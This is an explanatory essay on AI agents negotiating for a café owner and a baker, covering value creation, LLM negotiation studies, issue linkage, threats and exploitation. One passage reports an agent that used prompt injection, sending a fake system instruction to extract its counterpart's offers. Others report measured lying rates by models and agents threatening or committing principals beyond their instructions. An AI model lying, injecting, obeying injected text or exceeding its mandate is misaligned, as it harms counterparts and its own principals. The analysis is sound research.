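| Offer | Ana's surplus | Ben's surplus |
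|---|---|---|
| 05:00, 60 days, €2,400 | 400 | 400 |
| 05:00, 10 days, €2,250 | 400 | 750 |
| 08:00, 10 days, €1,650 | 400 | 350 |

Ben will like the package at €2,250 best. Since Ana does equally well under all three, his favourite also has the largest joint surplus. Her agent has found this trade without asking Ben for any figures, and can now keep those delivery and payment terms and argue about the price. Ben could mislead the agent by choosing a package he likes less, but Ana might then accept it.

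The offers do reveal how Ana would trade one term for another. If Ben suspects that she values the packages equally, he can work this out from the prices. The packages at €2,400 and €2,250 differ only in the payment date, so paying early must cost her €150. The packages at €2,250 and €1,650 differ only in the delivery time, so early delivery must be worth €600 to her. He still can't tell how much better any package is than her fallback, so the method protects her reservation value, which is generally more important to hide than her trade-offs.

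It also depends on the agent knowing what Ana wants. An agent that doesn't know about her cheap credit might offer 05:00 delivery at €2,400 with either payment date. Ben would choose the early payment, and Ana would get 250 when her agent believed it had got her 400. When an agent offers a choice of packages, the other side tends to pick the one the agent has priced most wrongly.

Victoria Medvec and Adam Galinsky, who study negotiation, describe a software company that began offering clients three packages at once. Clients could pay $1 million for the software within 30 days, $1.5 million for the same software within 120 days, or $1.35 million for an enhanced version within 30 days. The clients liked having a choice and profits rose, although one company's experience can't show how much of the rise came from the offers.

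### How often people miss the trade

Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) changed how researchers study negotiation. Game theorists had mostly asked what perfectly rational negotiators would do. Raiffa wanted to advise one negotiator on how to deal with another who makes ordinary human mistakes, which required studying those mistakes. *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation* (Tsay and Bazerman, 2009) reviews the research that followed.

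One of the most important mistakes negotiators make is the **fixed-pie belief**, the belief that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own. In a 1990 study by Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie, about two-thirds of negotiators began by wrongly assuming that the other side's interests were completely opposed to theirs. Those who realised their mistake early tended to do better.

The belief can even keep the two sides from noticing that they agree on an issue. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer reusable crates to cardboard boxes, but each assumes the other prefers cardboard. Ana may never ask for crates because she expects Ben to charge for them. In 1996 Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people failed to recognise shared preferences like this about half the time. About one time in five, they settled on terms that were worse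 for both sides than another available option.

Tsay and Bazerman describe other habits that make trades harder to agree on. Negotiators think less of a concession once the other side has made it, and many people care a lot about how they do relative to the other side. In one study they preferred getting $7 each to getting $8 while the other person got $10. If Ana feels this way about Ben, an agent that takes the $8 isn't doing what she wants, even though a researcher who counts only money would score her preference as a mistake.

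### How much value language models create, and how much they claim

In 2024, Tim Davidson and colleagues found that cooperative bargaining games were the hardest kind for the language models they tested. The best models have improved greatly since then.

Zhu and colleagues measured the joint surplus in PieArena using a job offer in which a recruiter and a candidate negotiate pay, start date, location and other terms. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times. The human comparison came from 23 pairs of business-school students. The researchers then ran the models again with scaffolding, software that makes a model track what the other side seems to want and plan its next move.

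| Negotiators | Share of the greatest possible joint surplus | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without scaffolding, GPT-5 beat the students and Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than them. With scaffolding, none of the 13 models did significantly worse. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, so the improvement seems to come from better information and planning, and there is no sign that the models became more generous. That fits the idea that an agent can create value by understanding the other side without caring about it. But the table combines the effects of tracking and planning, so it can't show how much the understanding contributed.

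GPT-5's advantage in claiming value was less consistent. When it bargained with students over the price of a property, it took 60.3% of the joint surplus. In a multi-issue job negotiation it took 46.2%, which Zhu and colleagues found was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. The two results are hard to compare because the students had received coaching on multi-issue bargaining just before the job exercise, and GPT-5 used the scaffolding throughout that exercise.

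Having more issues to trade also seems to reduce lying. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied at a rate of 23.3% in multi-issue negotiations and 50.4% in price-only ones, as judged by another language model. They suggest that claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check when price is the only issue. The negotiator's dilemma is another possible explanation. If the parties are only dividing a fixed amount, honesty about priorities can't create value, so a liar gives up less.

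### Bargaining when the agents already know the payoffs

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared language models with a theoretical benchmark instead of with people. They ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller in a supply chain, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The quantity affects the total profit, and the payment divides that profit between them. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was, so the seller had to infer it from the buyer's behaviour.

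The benchmark was a **perfect Bayesian equilibrium**, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and what the other side is doing, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers come in. Real negotiators rarely behave like this, but the equilibrium gives a reference point for how quickly they should reach a deal and how they should split the profit.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint profit, before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Each extra round reduces a deal's value in the experiment, and Liang and Xu calculate that the delay lost 21 to 34% of the possible profit. They treat this calculation as a stress test, not an estimate of how much profit would be lost in practice. When agents exchange offers in seconds, a few more rounds may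 hardly reduce a deal's value.

Some of the extra rounds also seem to have been useful. The strongest group of models took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest, and achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit, compared with 91.0%. The weakest group also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the strongest group never did.

Creating value and claiming it were quite separate abilities. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's strongest model was good at creating value, but as a seller facing other companies' models it kept only 27% of the profit. A prompt setting that told both agents how patient each side was had the largest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation that the researchers could explain.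 A principal can choose the setting for its own agent, so a café owner in a hurry could have an agent bargain as if the owner were patient.

These agents had an unusual amount of help. Their prompts included the payoff formulas and the possible levels of demand, so they didn't have to discover what the other side valued. The high scores are good evidence that models can reach a valuable deal once somebody has explained the situation to them, but Ana's agent would start with much less information.

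### Agents that misread each other

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case, in which each agent saw only its own payoffs. Models from two families negotiated job offers and supplier contracts, each with five issues and five possible settings per issue. Each agent had a table of how many points every setting was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same thing.

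The agents made a deal in 154 of 160 negotiations, but only one of those deals was on the Pareto frontier. On average, they left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed. In 76.6% of deals, they also missed the best setting on the shared-preference issue, although neither side would have had to give anything up to get it.

Missing the exact frontier is a minor failure, since there were 3,125 possible packages and a deal can miss it by only a few points. The agents' small advantage over chance is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues calculated that picking at random from the packages both sides would accept would leave 24.1% of the joint value unclaimed, only slightly more than the agents left. A random pick would also do about as well as the agents on the shared-preference issue. A figure like "80% of the available value" can therefore sound impressive when most acceptable deals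 would score nearly as high.

The researchers then asked each agent what it thought the other side wanted. The agents named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To see where the errors came from, the researchers showed transcripts of the negotiations to models that had not taken part and gave each model its own points table. These models identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when their own table matched that negotiator's priorities, and 51.6% of the time when it had the opposite priorities. The transcripts were the same, so the models must have been partly attributing their own priorities to the negotiator.

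If Ana's agent assumes that Ben cares most about the same issue as Ana does, it will treat the negotiation as a contest over that issue and find nothing to trade. This resembles the fixed-pie belief in human negotiators.

Li and colleagues also told some agents to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed others to misrepresent them. Those told to be truthful left 19.5% of the joint value unclaimed and the others left 21.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So the negotiator's dilemma was not the main reason these agents missed trades, since they missed them even when told to be truthful.

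Other tests also find that agents reach agreement more easily than they reach a good agreement. In the 160 tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached or came close to the frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time. For each model, only about 8% of the results were both near the frontier and reasonably even. These figures don't contradict GPT-5's 96% in PieArena, since a pair of agents can capture most of the possible value and still not get close enough to the frontier to count. The tests also differ in their models, scenarios and scoring, so it would be a mistake to rank the models across them.

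### Warmth, dominance and private information

An agent that can't guess what the other side wants can ask. Asking questions was among the tactics associated with success in the MIT negotiation competition that produced "Therapist 2.0". Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published the results in *PNAS* in 2026, and Liang and Xu put the final count at 182,812 negotiations and 286 people writing prompts. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The competition was held in February 2025, so the models were much weaker than today's.

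The researchers rated the agents on warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and on dominance, meaning how forcefully they pursued their own interests. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including whether they reached a deal and how much value they created. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but the more aggressive ones also caused more talks to collapse. Warm agents tended to be positive, express gratitude and ask questions, all of which were associated with more deals and better results. But entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. The competition also can't show whether friendliness itself helped or whether friendly agents found out more.

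Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its own priorities, when to walk away and what the other side might want. It kept this reasoning hidden, but still ranked in the 99th percentile for value creation, and its counterparts were the second most satisfied in the competition. Good inference can apparently replace some of the disclosure that the negotiator's dilemma discourages.

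Another successful entrant, "Inject+Voss", got its information by prompt injection. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes how it sent the other agent a fake system instruction to list three offers, from opening bid to best and final, with a promise that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. It then used the answers to bargain harder. The tactic worked very well for claiming value, but the agent's counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition. Ana might tell her agent exactly what to disclose and keep private, but a message like this could override her choice.

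Each negotiation in the competition was a one-off, so a dissatisfied counterpart could only walk away, with no later chance to retaliate or take its business elsewhere. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it.

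## Linking separate issues in one deal

So far Ana's agent and Ben have negotiated only the terms of the bread contract. Suppose Ana also runs a small catering business, which buys cakes from Ben under a separate standing order. Her agent could offer to buy more cakes if he makes the bread cheaper, or threaten to stop buying them if he doesn't. Both moves are **issue linkage**, which means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another.

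Logrolling also ties issues together, but only issues already under negotiation, and both sides give something up. Linkage can bring in an issue nobody had planned to discuss, and one side can use it as leverage without conceding anything.

### How an added issue changes the deal

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, used a range of international cases to argue that the parties often choose which issues to negotiate. Adding or removing an issue can create or widen a zone of possible agreement. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or give one side a gain through power alone.

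Adding another issue could open a zone for Ana and Ben. Suppose the hotel raises its offer, so that Ben needs at least €2,300 for Ana's bread, while she will still pay at most €2,200. Ana would also pay up to €350 a month for pastries, but they would cost Ben €150 to bake and €250 to deliver, so neither deal works alone. If the bread van also carries the pastries, though, Ben doesn't need a second trip. He then needs €2,450 for everything and Ana would pay up to €2,550, so a price of €2,500 leaves each of them €50 better off.

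Adding an issue can also close a zone of possible agreement. Under the original terms, the bread contract had a joint surplus of €400. Suppose Ben insists that Ana also switch to the coffee he sells, which would bring him €200 a month and cost her €700 in lost customers. The joint surplus would then be €400 + €200 − €700 = −€100, so no price would be acceptable to both, and they could save the bread deal only by dropping the coffee.

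The pastry deal works because one van can do two jobs. If two issues don't affect each other's costs or benefits, and the parties know what each is worth and can pay each other freely, linking them adds nothing to the joint surplus. They can settle each issue separately and pay compensation to whoever loses on it.

Paying another country to sign a treaty is politically awkward, so governments often can't do it. But a country that would lose from one agreement may still sign it if it gains from another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain how linkage can help countries complete more agreements that benefit both sides. They observed, however, that most well-publicised linkage proposals seemed instead to be attempts by countries with a strong position on one issue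 to extend it to others. Around 1970, for example, the Nixon administration got Japan to accept limits on its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War.

Linkage also makes negotiations more work to conduct. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that both of these earlier works emphasised this problem. AI agents can take over most of the work of haggling, but they do less to reduce the work of finding out what Ana thinks of Ben's pastries, because somebody still has to ask her.

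### Why worthwhile deals fail when values are private

Linking issues can help with a problem that arises even when only one item is for sale. Suppose Ana is selling a used coffee grinder that is worth €40 to her and €60 to Ben. Neither knows the other's figure, and each thinks anything from €0 to €100 is equally likely. They agree to name a price at the same time. If Ben's price is at least as high as Ana's, he buys the grinder at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise, she keeps it.

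Ana may get a better price by asking for more than the grinder is worth to her, but she risks losing the sale. Ben has a similar reason to offer less than it is worth to him. When both balance price against that risk as well as they can, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus €25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus €8.33. Ana therefore asks for €51.67 and Ben offers €48.33, so they make no deal, although the grinder is worth €20 more to him than to her.

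Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, under certain conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. They assume that the buyer and seller care only about their own gain, that each knows only their own value, and that the ranges of possible values overlap. They also assume that either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and that no outsider adds money.

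The proof covers every negotiation procedure, including long exchanges of offers in ordinary prose. A broker who privately asked each party for their value could then do whatever the two would have done in a negotiation. If Ana could gain by lying to that broker, she could have gained by bargaining differently in the negotiation itself. The proof therefore only needs to show that no broker can get honest answers from both sides and still complete every worthwhile trade.

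In the grinder example, naming prices and splitting the difference is the best available procedure. The two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least €25, so about 56% of the worthwhile trades happen. These capture 84% of the total possible gain, because the missed trades are those with the smallest gains. For every worthwhile trade to happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least €16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average gain if they all happened.

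The spread of possible values affects whether agents can trade efficiently. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a case where the seller's value is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's is always 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then leads to a trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. Selfishness also matters, because if both agents gave the other side's gains full weight (a = 1), neither would have a reason to exaggerate and they could simply exchange their true values.

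When two items are for sale, whether trade can be fully efficient depends on who owns what at the start. Suppose Ana owns a grinder, Ben owns the matching coffee machine, and the two are worth much more as a set. Whoever buys the other's item completes the set, so they may offer far more than that item alone is worth to its owner. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) shows that fully efficient trade is possible in cases like this, but impossible if one person starts with both items. The pattern reverses for two different items that partly replace each other. Efficient trade is then possible if one person starts with both, particularly when that person would be better off giving one up, as an owner of overlapping patents might be if each carries a yearly fee.

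### Linking many similar decisions

Suppose Ana and Ben have to decide, without using money, whether the bread comes in crates or boxes and whether Ben slices it. Each of them cares either a little or a lot about each question, with equal odds. If they disagree about the crates, both will say they care a lot, so asking who cares more doesn't help and the best they can do is toss a coin.

Two people can do better than tossing a coin over each disagreement if they settle two questions together. Each must mark exactly one question as important. If they disagree about a question that only one of them marked, that person gets their way. If both or neither marked it, they toss a coin. When they disagree and one person cares more about the question, tossing a coin for each question separately would decide against that person half the time. Under the linked rule, this happens only a quarter of the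 time, as Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) calculate in the extended version of a paper published in *Econometrica* in 2007.

Their general method, set out in the final manuscript, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, fixes how many times each side can make each claim across any number of similar decisions. A seller who is reluctant to sell half of such items on average must label exactly half of them "reluctant". The rule then treats both sides' reports as true and picks the outcome that would be efficient if they were. She can still lie about which items are which, but labeling an item she wants to sell "reluctant" uses up a label she needs for an item she would rather keep. Her best strategy is therefore to be as truthful as the limit allows.

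In one of their examples, the seller values each item at 0 or 8 and the buyer values it at 10 or 2, with equal odds. An item should change hands unless the seller's value is 8 and the buyer's is 2. If that always happened, the average gain would be 3.5 per item. When items are sold one at a time, a simple rule achieves 3.125 and an improved one 3.33. Both fall short of 3.5 because they have to block some good trades to discourage lying.

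Under the linked rule, each side marks exactly half the items as ones it is keen to trade, and an item changes hands unless both sides marked it as reluctant. The budget sometimes forces a lie. A seller who happens to be keen on 53 items out of 100 has to misreport three of them. If those forced misreports fall at random, then

average gain per item = 3.5 − 4m,

where m is the share of items that each side has to misreport on average.

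| Items linked | Share misreported (m) | Average gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2.50 |
| 10 | 12.3% | 3.01 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 3.34 |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 3.45 |

Jackson and Sonnenschein write that linking even two items helps in this example, and they leave the calculation to the reader. If the forced misreports are random, linking two items does harm, because a reluctant seller sometimes has to sell to a reluctant buyer and together they lose 6. It takes about a hundred linked items to do better than the improved rule for single items. If a program places both sides' forced misreports where they do the least damage, linking two items yields 3.31, which is more than the simple rule yields but less than the improved one.

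The general theorem concerns large numbers of decisions. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many. Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined method for bargaining problems that reduces the shortfall much faster. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), corrected a mistake in the original paper's definition of how truthful the reports would be, and the theorem still holds.

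Most of the method's assumptions fail in real deals. Someone has to know how often a seller is reluctant, or the budget will be wrong. The decisions also have to be independent, and they aren't if a rise in the price of flour makes Ben reluctant about everything at once. One decision can't change the value of another, so the method doesn't work for the shared van. Each side has to accept or reject the whole package, since otherwise it could back out of the items where its budget worked against it. If the decisions are spread over time, both sides have to be patient enough to care about the later ones.

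Ana and Ben could still use a modest version of the idea. They could agree that her agent may mark four deliveries a month as urgent and that his may mark four as hard to make. Neither agent could then call every delivery an emergency, and each would learn something true about the other side's needs.

### Offers and threats

Ana's agent is trying to get €250 off the monthly bread bill, and it can bring cakes into the deal in two ways. It could offer Ben a new cake order that is worth €300 a month to him and costs Ana €50 more than her current supplier. Or it could threaten to cancel her standing cake order with him, which would cost Ben €300 and Ana €50.

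| | Change for Ana | Change for Ben | Change in joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer: new order for €250 off the bread | +200 | +50 | +250 |
| Threat: Ben gives in and cuts the price by €250 | +250 | −250 | 0 |
| Threat: Ben refuses and the agent cancels | −50 | −300 | −350 |

The amounts at stake are the same, but only the offer creates value. Ben gives in to the threat because losing €250 is better than losing €300, and this only moves money from him to Ana.

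The threat also weakens Ben's usual protection, which is his power to say no. On the original bread contract he would accept no less than €1,800, but after the cut he receives €1,750. He could still refuse and switch to the hotel, but he accepts because the agent's threat means he would lose the cake order as well.

Carrying out the threat would leave Ana €50 worse off, so Ben might suspect a bluff. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. An agent with a fixed instruction to cancel doesn't have that freedom, so its threat might be more convincing than Ana's. If Ben's agent has a fixed instruction never to give in to threats, the result is the one shown in the last row of the table.

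Giving Ben's interests some weight makes the agent more careful with threats but doesn't stop it from making them. Let q be the chance that Ben refuses, and suppose the agent would then cancel. On average, making the threat changes the agent's objective by

(1 − q) × 250 × (1 − a) − q × (50 + 300a).

If a is zero, the threat looks worthwhile as long as the chance that Ben will refuse is below 83%. The limit falls to 38% at a = 0.5 and to 7% at a = 0.9. So even an agent that cares a good deal about Ben will threaten him when it is confident that he will give in. Reliably preventing this requires a side constraint, which in turn requires some account of which threats are impermissible.

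### Whether the threat is coercive

Philosophers distinguish threats from offers by asking whether a proposal would make someone worse or better off compared with some baseline. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* traces much of the debate over which baseline to use to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who used two. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. When the baselines conflict, Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat.

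If Ana has signed up for a year of cakes, Ben faces a threat under both of Nozick's baselines, because the order would normally continue and she ought to honour it. If she may cancel whenever she likes, the baselines differ, because the order would normally continue but she has no moral duty to keep buying. Ben prefers the normal course of events, so on Nozick's view he still faces a threat.

Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Ana's agent could similarly describe its proposal as an offer of next month's cake order on new terms, which include cheaper bread.

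Ana's right to cancel is decisive under Alan Wertheimer's account of coercion. As Gauthier describes it in *Just Bargains*, a proposal is coercive only if it leaves the recipient with no reasonable choice but to accept and leaves them worse off than they have a right to be in relation to the person making it. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a drowning swimmer meets both conditions, because the swimmer has a right to be rescued. A prosecutor who offers a plea bargain doesn't meet the second, because the defendant has no right to avoid prosecution.

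If Ana is free to cancel her cake order, Ben has no right to it, so on Wertheimer's account her agent is bargaining hard but not coercing him. If she has promised to keep buying, her agent is proposing to break that promise, which is coercive only if Ben has no reasonable alternative. He probably has one if he can replace the €300 of business or claim compensation, but he may not if the loss would close the bakery.

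The wording of the test matters. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article on paying people to take part in medical research, summarises Wertheimer as asking whether a proposal would leave someone worse off than they would *otherwise* be. By that standard, cancelling the cakes counts against Ana even if she is free to cancel them. Kiener also describes philosophers who object when a person ties a legitimate act to an unsuitable demand, as a blackmailer does by threatening to report a real crime. That objection seems hard to apply to cakes and bread, since customers often use one purchase to get a better price on another, and Ben can do the same.

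If Ana may freely cancel, the verdict on coercion changes for Wertheimer but not for Nozick. The money is the same either way. Ana's threat can be within her rights and still cost Ben €250 without creating any value, so a rule that stops agents from coercing people would still allow many worthless threats.

### Issues the principal never mentioned

Ana asked her agent to renegotiate the bread contract. She said nothing about cakes, so the agent's threat put her catering business at risk without her permission, and she may be surprised to learn of it. Even if the threat works, Ben may bake her next wedding cake with less care.

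There is still a case for letting an agent raise new issues. Ana is unlikely to think of every useful trade before the talks begin, and a human negotiator who never looked beyond the agenda would be a poor one. In the pastry example, an agent that could discuss only bread would have correctly reported that it could not reach a deal.

Linking issues is risky because the agent has the least information about those Ana hasn't mentioned. Suppose Ben offers €200 off each month if she buys all her bread from him for two years. The agent calculates a saving of €4,800, but it hasn't been told that Ana plans to start baking her own sourdough in six months, which would earn her €400 a month. The exclusive contract would cost her €7,200 over the remaining 18 months, leaving her €2,400 worse off. An agent with no information about an interest should treat its value as unknown, but it is easy to build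 one that treats it as zero.

Agreeing to terms on a new issue is also riskier than raising it. If the agent asks Ben what he would charge for pastries, the worst likely result is that he guesses Ana is unhappy with her current supplier. If the agent signs for two years of pastries, Ana has to pay for them. General permission to "get the best deal" plausibly covers asking the question, but it is much weaker evidence that she meant to give up her freedom to bake. If a deal on the new issue would harm outsiders, such as the neighbours, even her permission may not be enough.

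### Rules for adding issues, and what they cost

The simplest rule is for the agent to ask before it adds an issue. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that Ana would object, L is what she would lose if the agent went ahead anyway, and c is the cost of asking her. For the exclusive contract, even a 5% chance of losing €2,400 is worth €120, far more than a few minutes of her time. Unfortunately, p and L are just what an agent with missing information is likely to get wrong. A cruder rule based on the type of term would be safer: always ask about terms that restrict what Ana can do elsewhere or that would be hard to undo.

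Asking Ana can lose both sides money when she is slow to reply. If Ben signs with the hotel while she is serving customers, they each miss out on the €50 they would have gained from the bread and pastries. Ana could avoid some of these losses by approving certain kinds of additions in advance, such as any food order under €400 that she can cancel within a month.

Her agent could also discuss new issues freely but tell Ben that anything outside the bread contract needs her approval. This lets the agent and Ben keep looking for trades. However, Ben may hold back his best price until she can commit, and he may suspect that the approval requirement is a trick to get one more concession.

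A ban on threats involving other business would cost Ana €250 in the cake example, but wouldn't reduce the joint surplus. It would also protect her from losing €50 when a threat fails. However, threats can be hard to tell from honest warnings. If Ana is already thinking of dropping the cakes because they are too expensive, her agent should be able to tell Ben, who may want to lower the cake price to keep the order. To tell a warning from a threat, the agent could ask Ana whether she would cancel even if the bread price were not in dispute. Only she knows the answer, so Ben would have to take the agent's word.

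Finally, the agent could ask for separate prices as well as a price for the package. If Ben wants €2,300 for bread, €400 for pastries and €2,450 for both, Ana can see that buying them together saves her €250. If the package costs as much as the two parts, she has no reason to link them. This rule also gives up some gains, because separate prices reveal a lot about Ben's costs. He may offer no pastries at all rather than show her agent how little the extra delivery costs him.

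## Dividing the gains, and when a bargain exploits the counterpart

Ana and Ben can create a joint surplus of €1,150 a month by trading early delivery for early payment, though this figure still doesn't account for the neighbours' sleep. The price determines how much each of them gets. At €2,075, they gain €575 each. But if Ana's agent has worked out that Ben would take anything above €1,500, it can offer him €1,501, which gives Ana €1,149 and Ben €1.

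Either way, Ben does better than he would with the hotel and Ana does better than she would with another bakery. The same is true at every price in between, so showing that a deal benefits both sides doesn't show that it is fair.

### Arguments for an equal split

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked which deal two rational bargainers would settle on. His answer, the **Nash bargaining solution**, is the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If Ana and Ben care only about money and value every euro equally, that means maximising

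S_P × S_C.

The product is 575 × 575 = 330,625 at a price of €2,075, but only 1,149 × 1 = 1,149 at €1,501. An agent that maximizes this product would aim for an even split. Putting a weight on Ben's surplus can't make an agent do that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), revised in 2022, lists the four conditions from which Nash derived his rule. Nobody can improve the deal for one side without hurting the other. The deal doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each side's satisfaction. Two sides in identical positions get the same. Removing options that neither side would have chosen doesn't change the deal.

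These are conditions on rational agreement, and the rule can look odd as a standard of fairness. Suppose Ben is so short of cash that the first few euros he gains matter much more to him than later ones, and his satisfaction rises with the square root of his surplus. The product is then largest when Ana gains €767 and Ben €383. Ben gets less because he needs the money more, which makes losing the deal worse for him.

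In *Split the Pie*, Nalebuff (2023) defends the equal split as fair. In his example, Anju can earn 1% on her $5,000, or $50, and Bharat can earn 2% on his $20,000, or $400. If they pool their money, they earn 3%, or $750. Most people would pay both 3%, so that Anju gets $150 and Bharat $600. Nalebuff objects that they would have earned $450 separately, so the negotiation is about the extra $300, which he calls the pie. Neither can get any of it without the other, so he gives each of them half, which leaves Anju with $200 and Bharat with $550.

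Nalebuff's rule doesn't always favour the smaller party. If Bharat could earn 2.9% alone, the pie would be $120. Paying both of them 3% would give him only $20, compared with $60 under an equal split. *Testing the "Theory of the Pie" approach to Negotiation* (Ayres, Cain and Nalebuff, 2023) describes proportional division as the typical default and registers an experiment to test whether people can learn the alternative.

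Nalebuff goes further and claims that both sides always have equal power, which doesn't follow from their being equally necessary. Ben can block the deal as easily as Ana can, but if he has to pay his staff on Friday, he can't hold out as long. *A kinder, gentler deal*, a review of Nalebuff's book in strategy+business, points out that it is hard to persuade everyone to accept an equal split, especially those who think they have the stronger position.

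Both rules also take each side's fallback as given. If the hotel closes and Ben has no other buyer, his reservation value falls from €300 to zero, and an equal split of the larger surplus lowers his price by €150. In the encyclopedia's harsher example, a burglary leaves a traveller with only a phone to sell. With more time she might get $1,000 for it, but she needs money now and would accept $100 from the only buyer around. If the buyer would pay up to $200, the Nash solution is $150, and the rule cannot account for the burglary.

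An agent can take advantage of this too. If Ana's agent falsely claims that another bakery would leave her €1,000 instead of €800, the pie appears to shrink to €950. An "equal" split then gives her €100 more than she should get, which is half of the exaggeration. Nalebuff proposes settling such figures with data. When his mother was buying the house she rented, he and the owner set the market price from recent sales on her street and split the real estate commission they had saved. This method works less well for a private offer from another bakery.

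An equal split can also give the wrong answer when every figure is correct. In the encyclopedia's example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the joint surplus. An equal split would have her pay about $500,000, so by that standard she is exploiting the seller.

### What makes a bargain exploitative

**Exploitation** means taking unfair advantage of someone. It can leave the victim worse off than no deal would, as slavery does, but philosophers have mostly argued about cases like the hiker's, where both sides gain. The hiker is better off buying the water than going without it, but worse off than if she had paid a fair price.

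This requires some account of a fair price. Alan Wertheimer defines it as the price the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or distress. Suppose other cafés pay €1,900 for bread on the terms Ana wants, but they all have contracts until next year, so Ben can't sell to them now. By Wertheimer's standard, €1,501 would be unfair and €1,900 would be fair, although at €1,900 Ana would gain €750 and Ben only €400. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* reports that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds this standard too conservative, because if the market is unjust, its prices may be unjust as well.

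Other philosophers look at how the weaker side became weak. Hillel Steiner, for instance, counts a low wage as exploitation only if an earlier injustice made it possible. Matt Zwolinski disagrees. He thinks a rescuer who demands everything a person lost in the desert owns is exploiting them, even if they got lost through their own bad planning. Conversely, a builder who charges the normal price to replace a house that an arsonist destroyed profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone.

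Wertheimer and Zwolinski, then, would judge the bargain by the terms Ben gets and by how Ana's agent used his situation to get them. John Locke made a similar point in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town with a famine, where the general price was high, but could not charge one captain £5,000 for a £100 anchor because his ship was in distress. An agent that works out each counterpart's limit and sets the price just inside it does on every sale what Locke objected to.

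### Hard cases

A low price can come about without pressure. Suppose Ben doesn't know how much early bread is worth to Ana and proposes €1,600. Her agent, which would have paid €1,900, accepts. The price is well below Wertheimer's standard, and the agent has benefited from Ben's ignorance. But getting information takes effort, and people may fairly profit from it, as universities do when they charge for teaching. If Ana's agent looked up local prices and Ben didn't bother to, "exploitation" seems too strong a word. The word would fit better if Ben relied on an agent that could never have found out.

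The use of a weakness is harder to judge, because the whole trade between Ana and Ben rests on one. Early payment is worth €500 to him only because he has an expensive overdraft. It costs Ana €150, and charging him something in between is ordinary business. Charging €499 looks different, particularly if he is in debt because a big customer went bankrupt. If he is in debt because he bought a sports car, many people would be less sympathetic. There is also a practical worry that people will take more risks if others have to give them good terms whenever a gamble fails. Ana's agent will seldom know which story is true, so it can't easily follow a rule that depends on the answer. (A threat to cancel Ben's cake order is worse in one respect, since the agent would be creating the pressure.)

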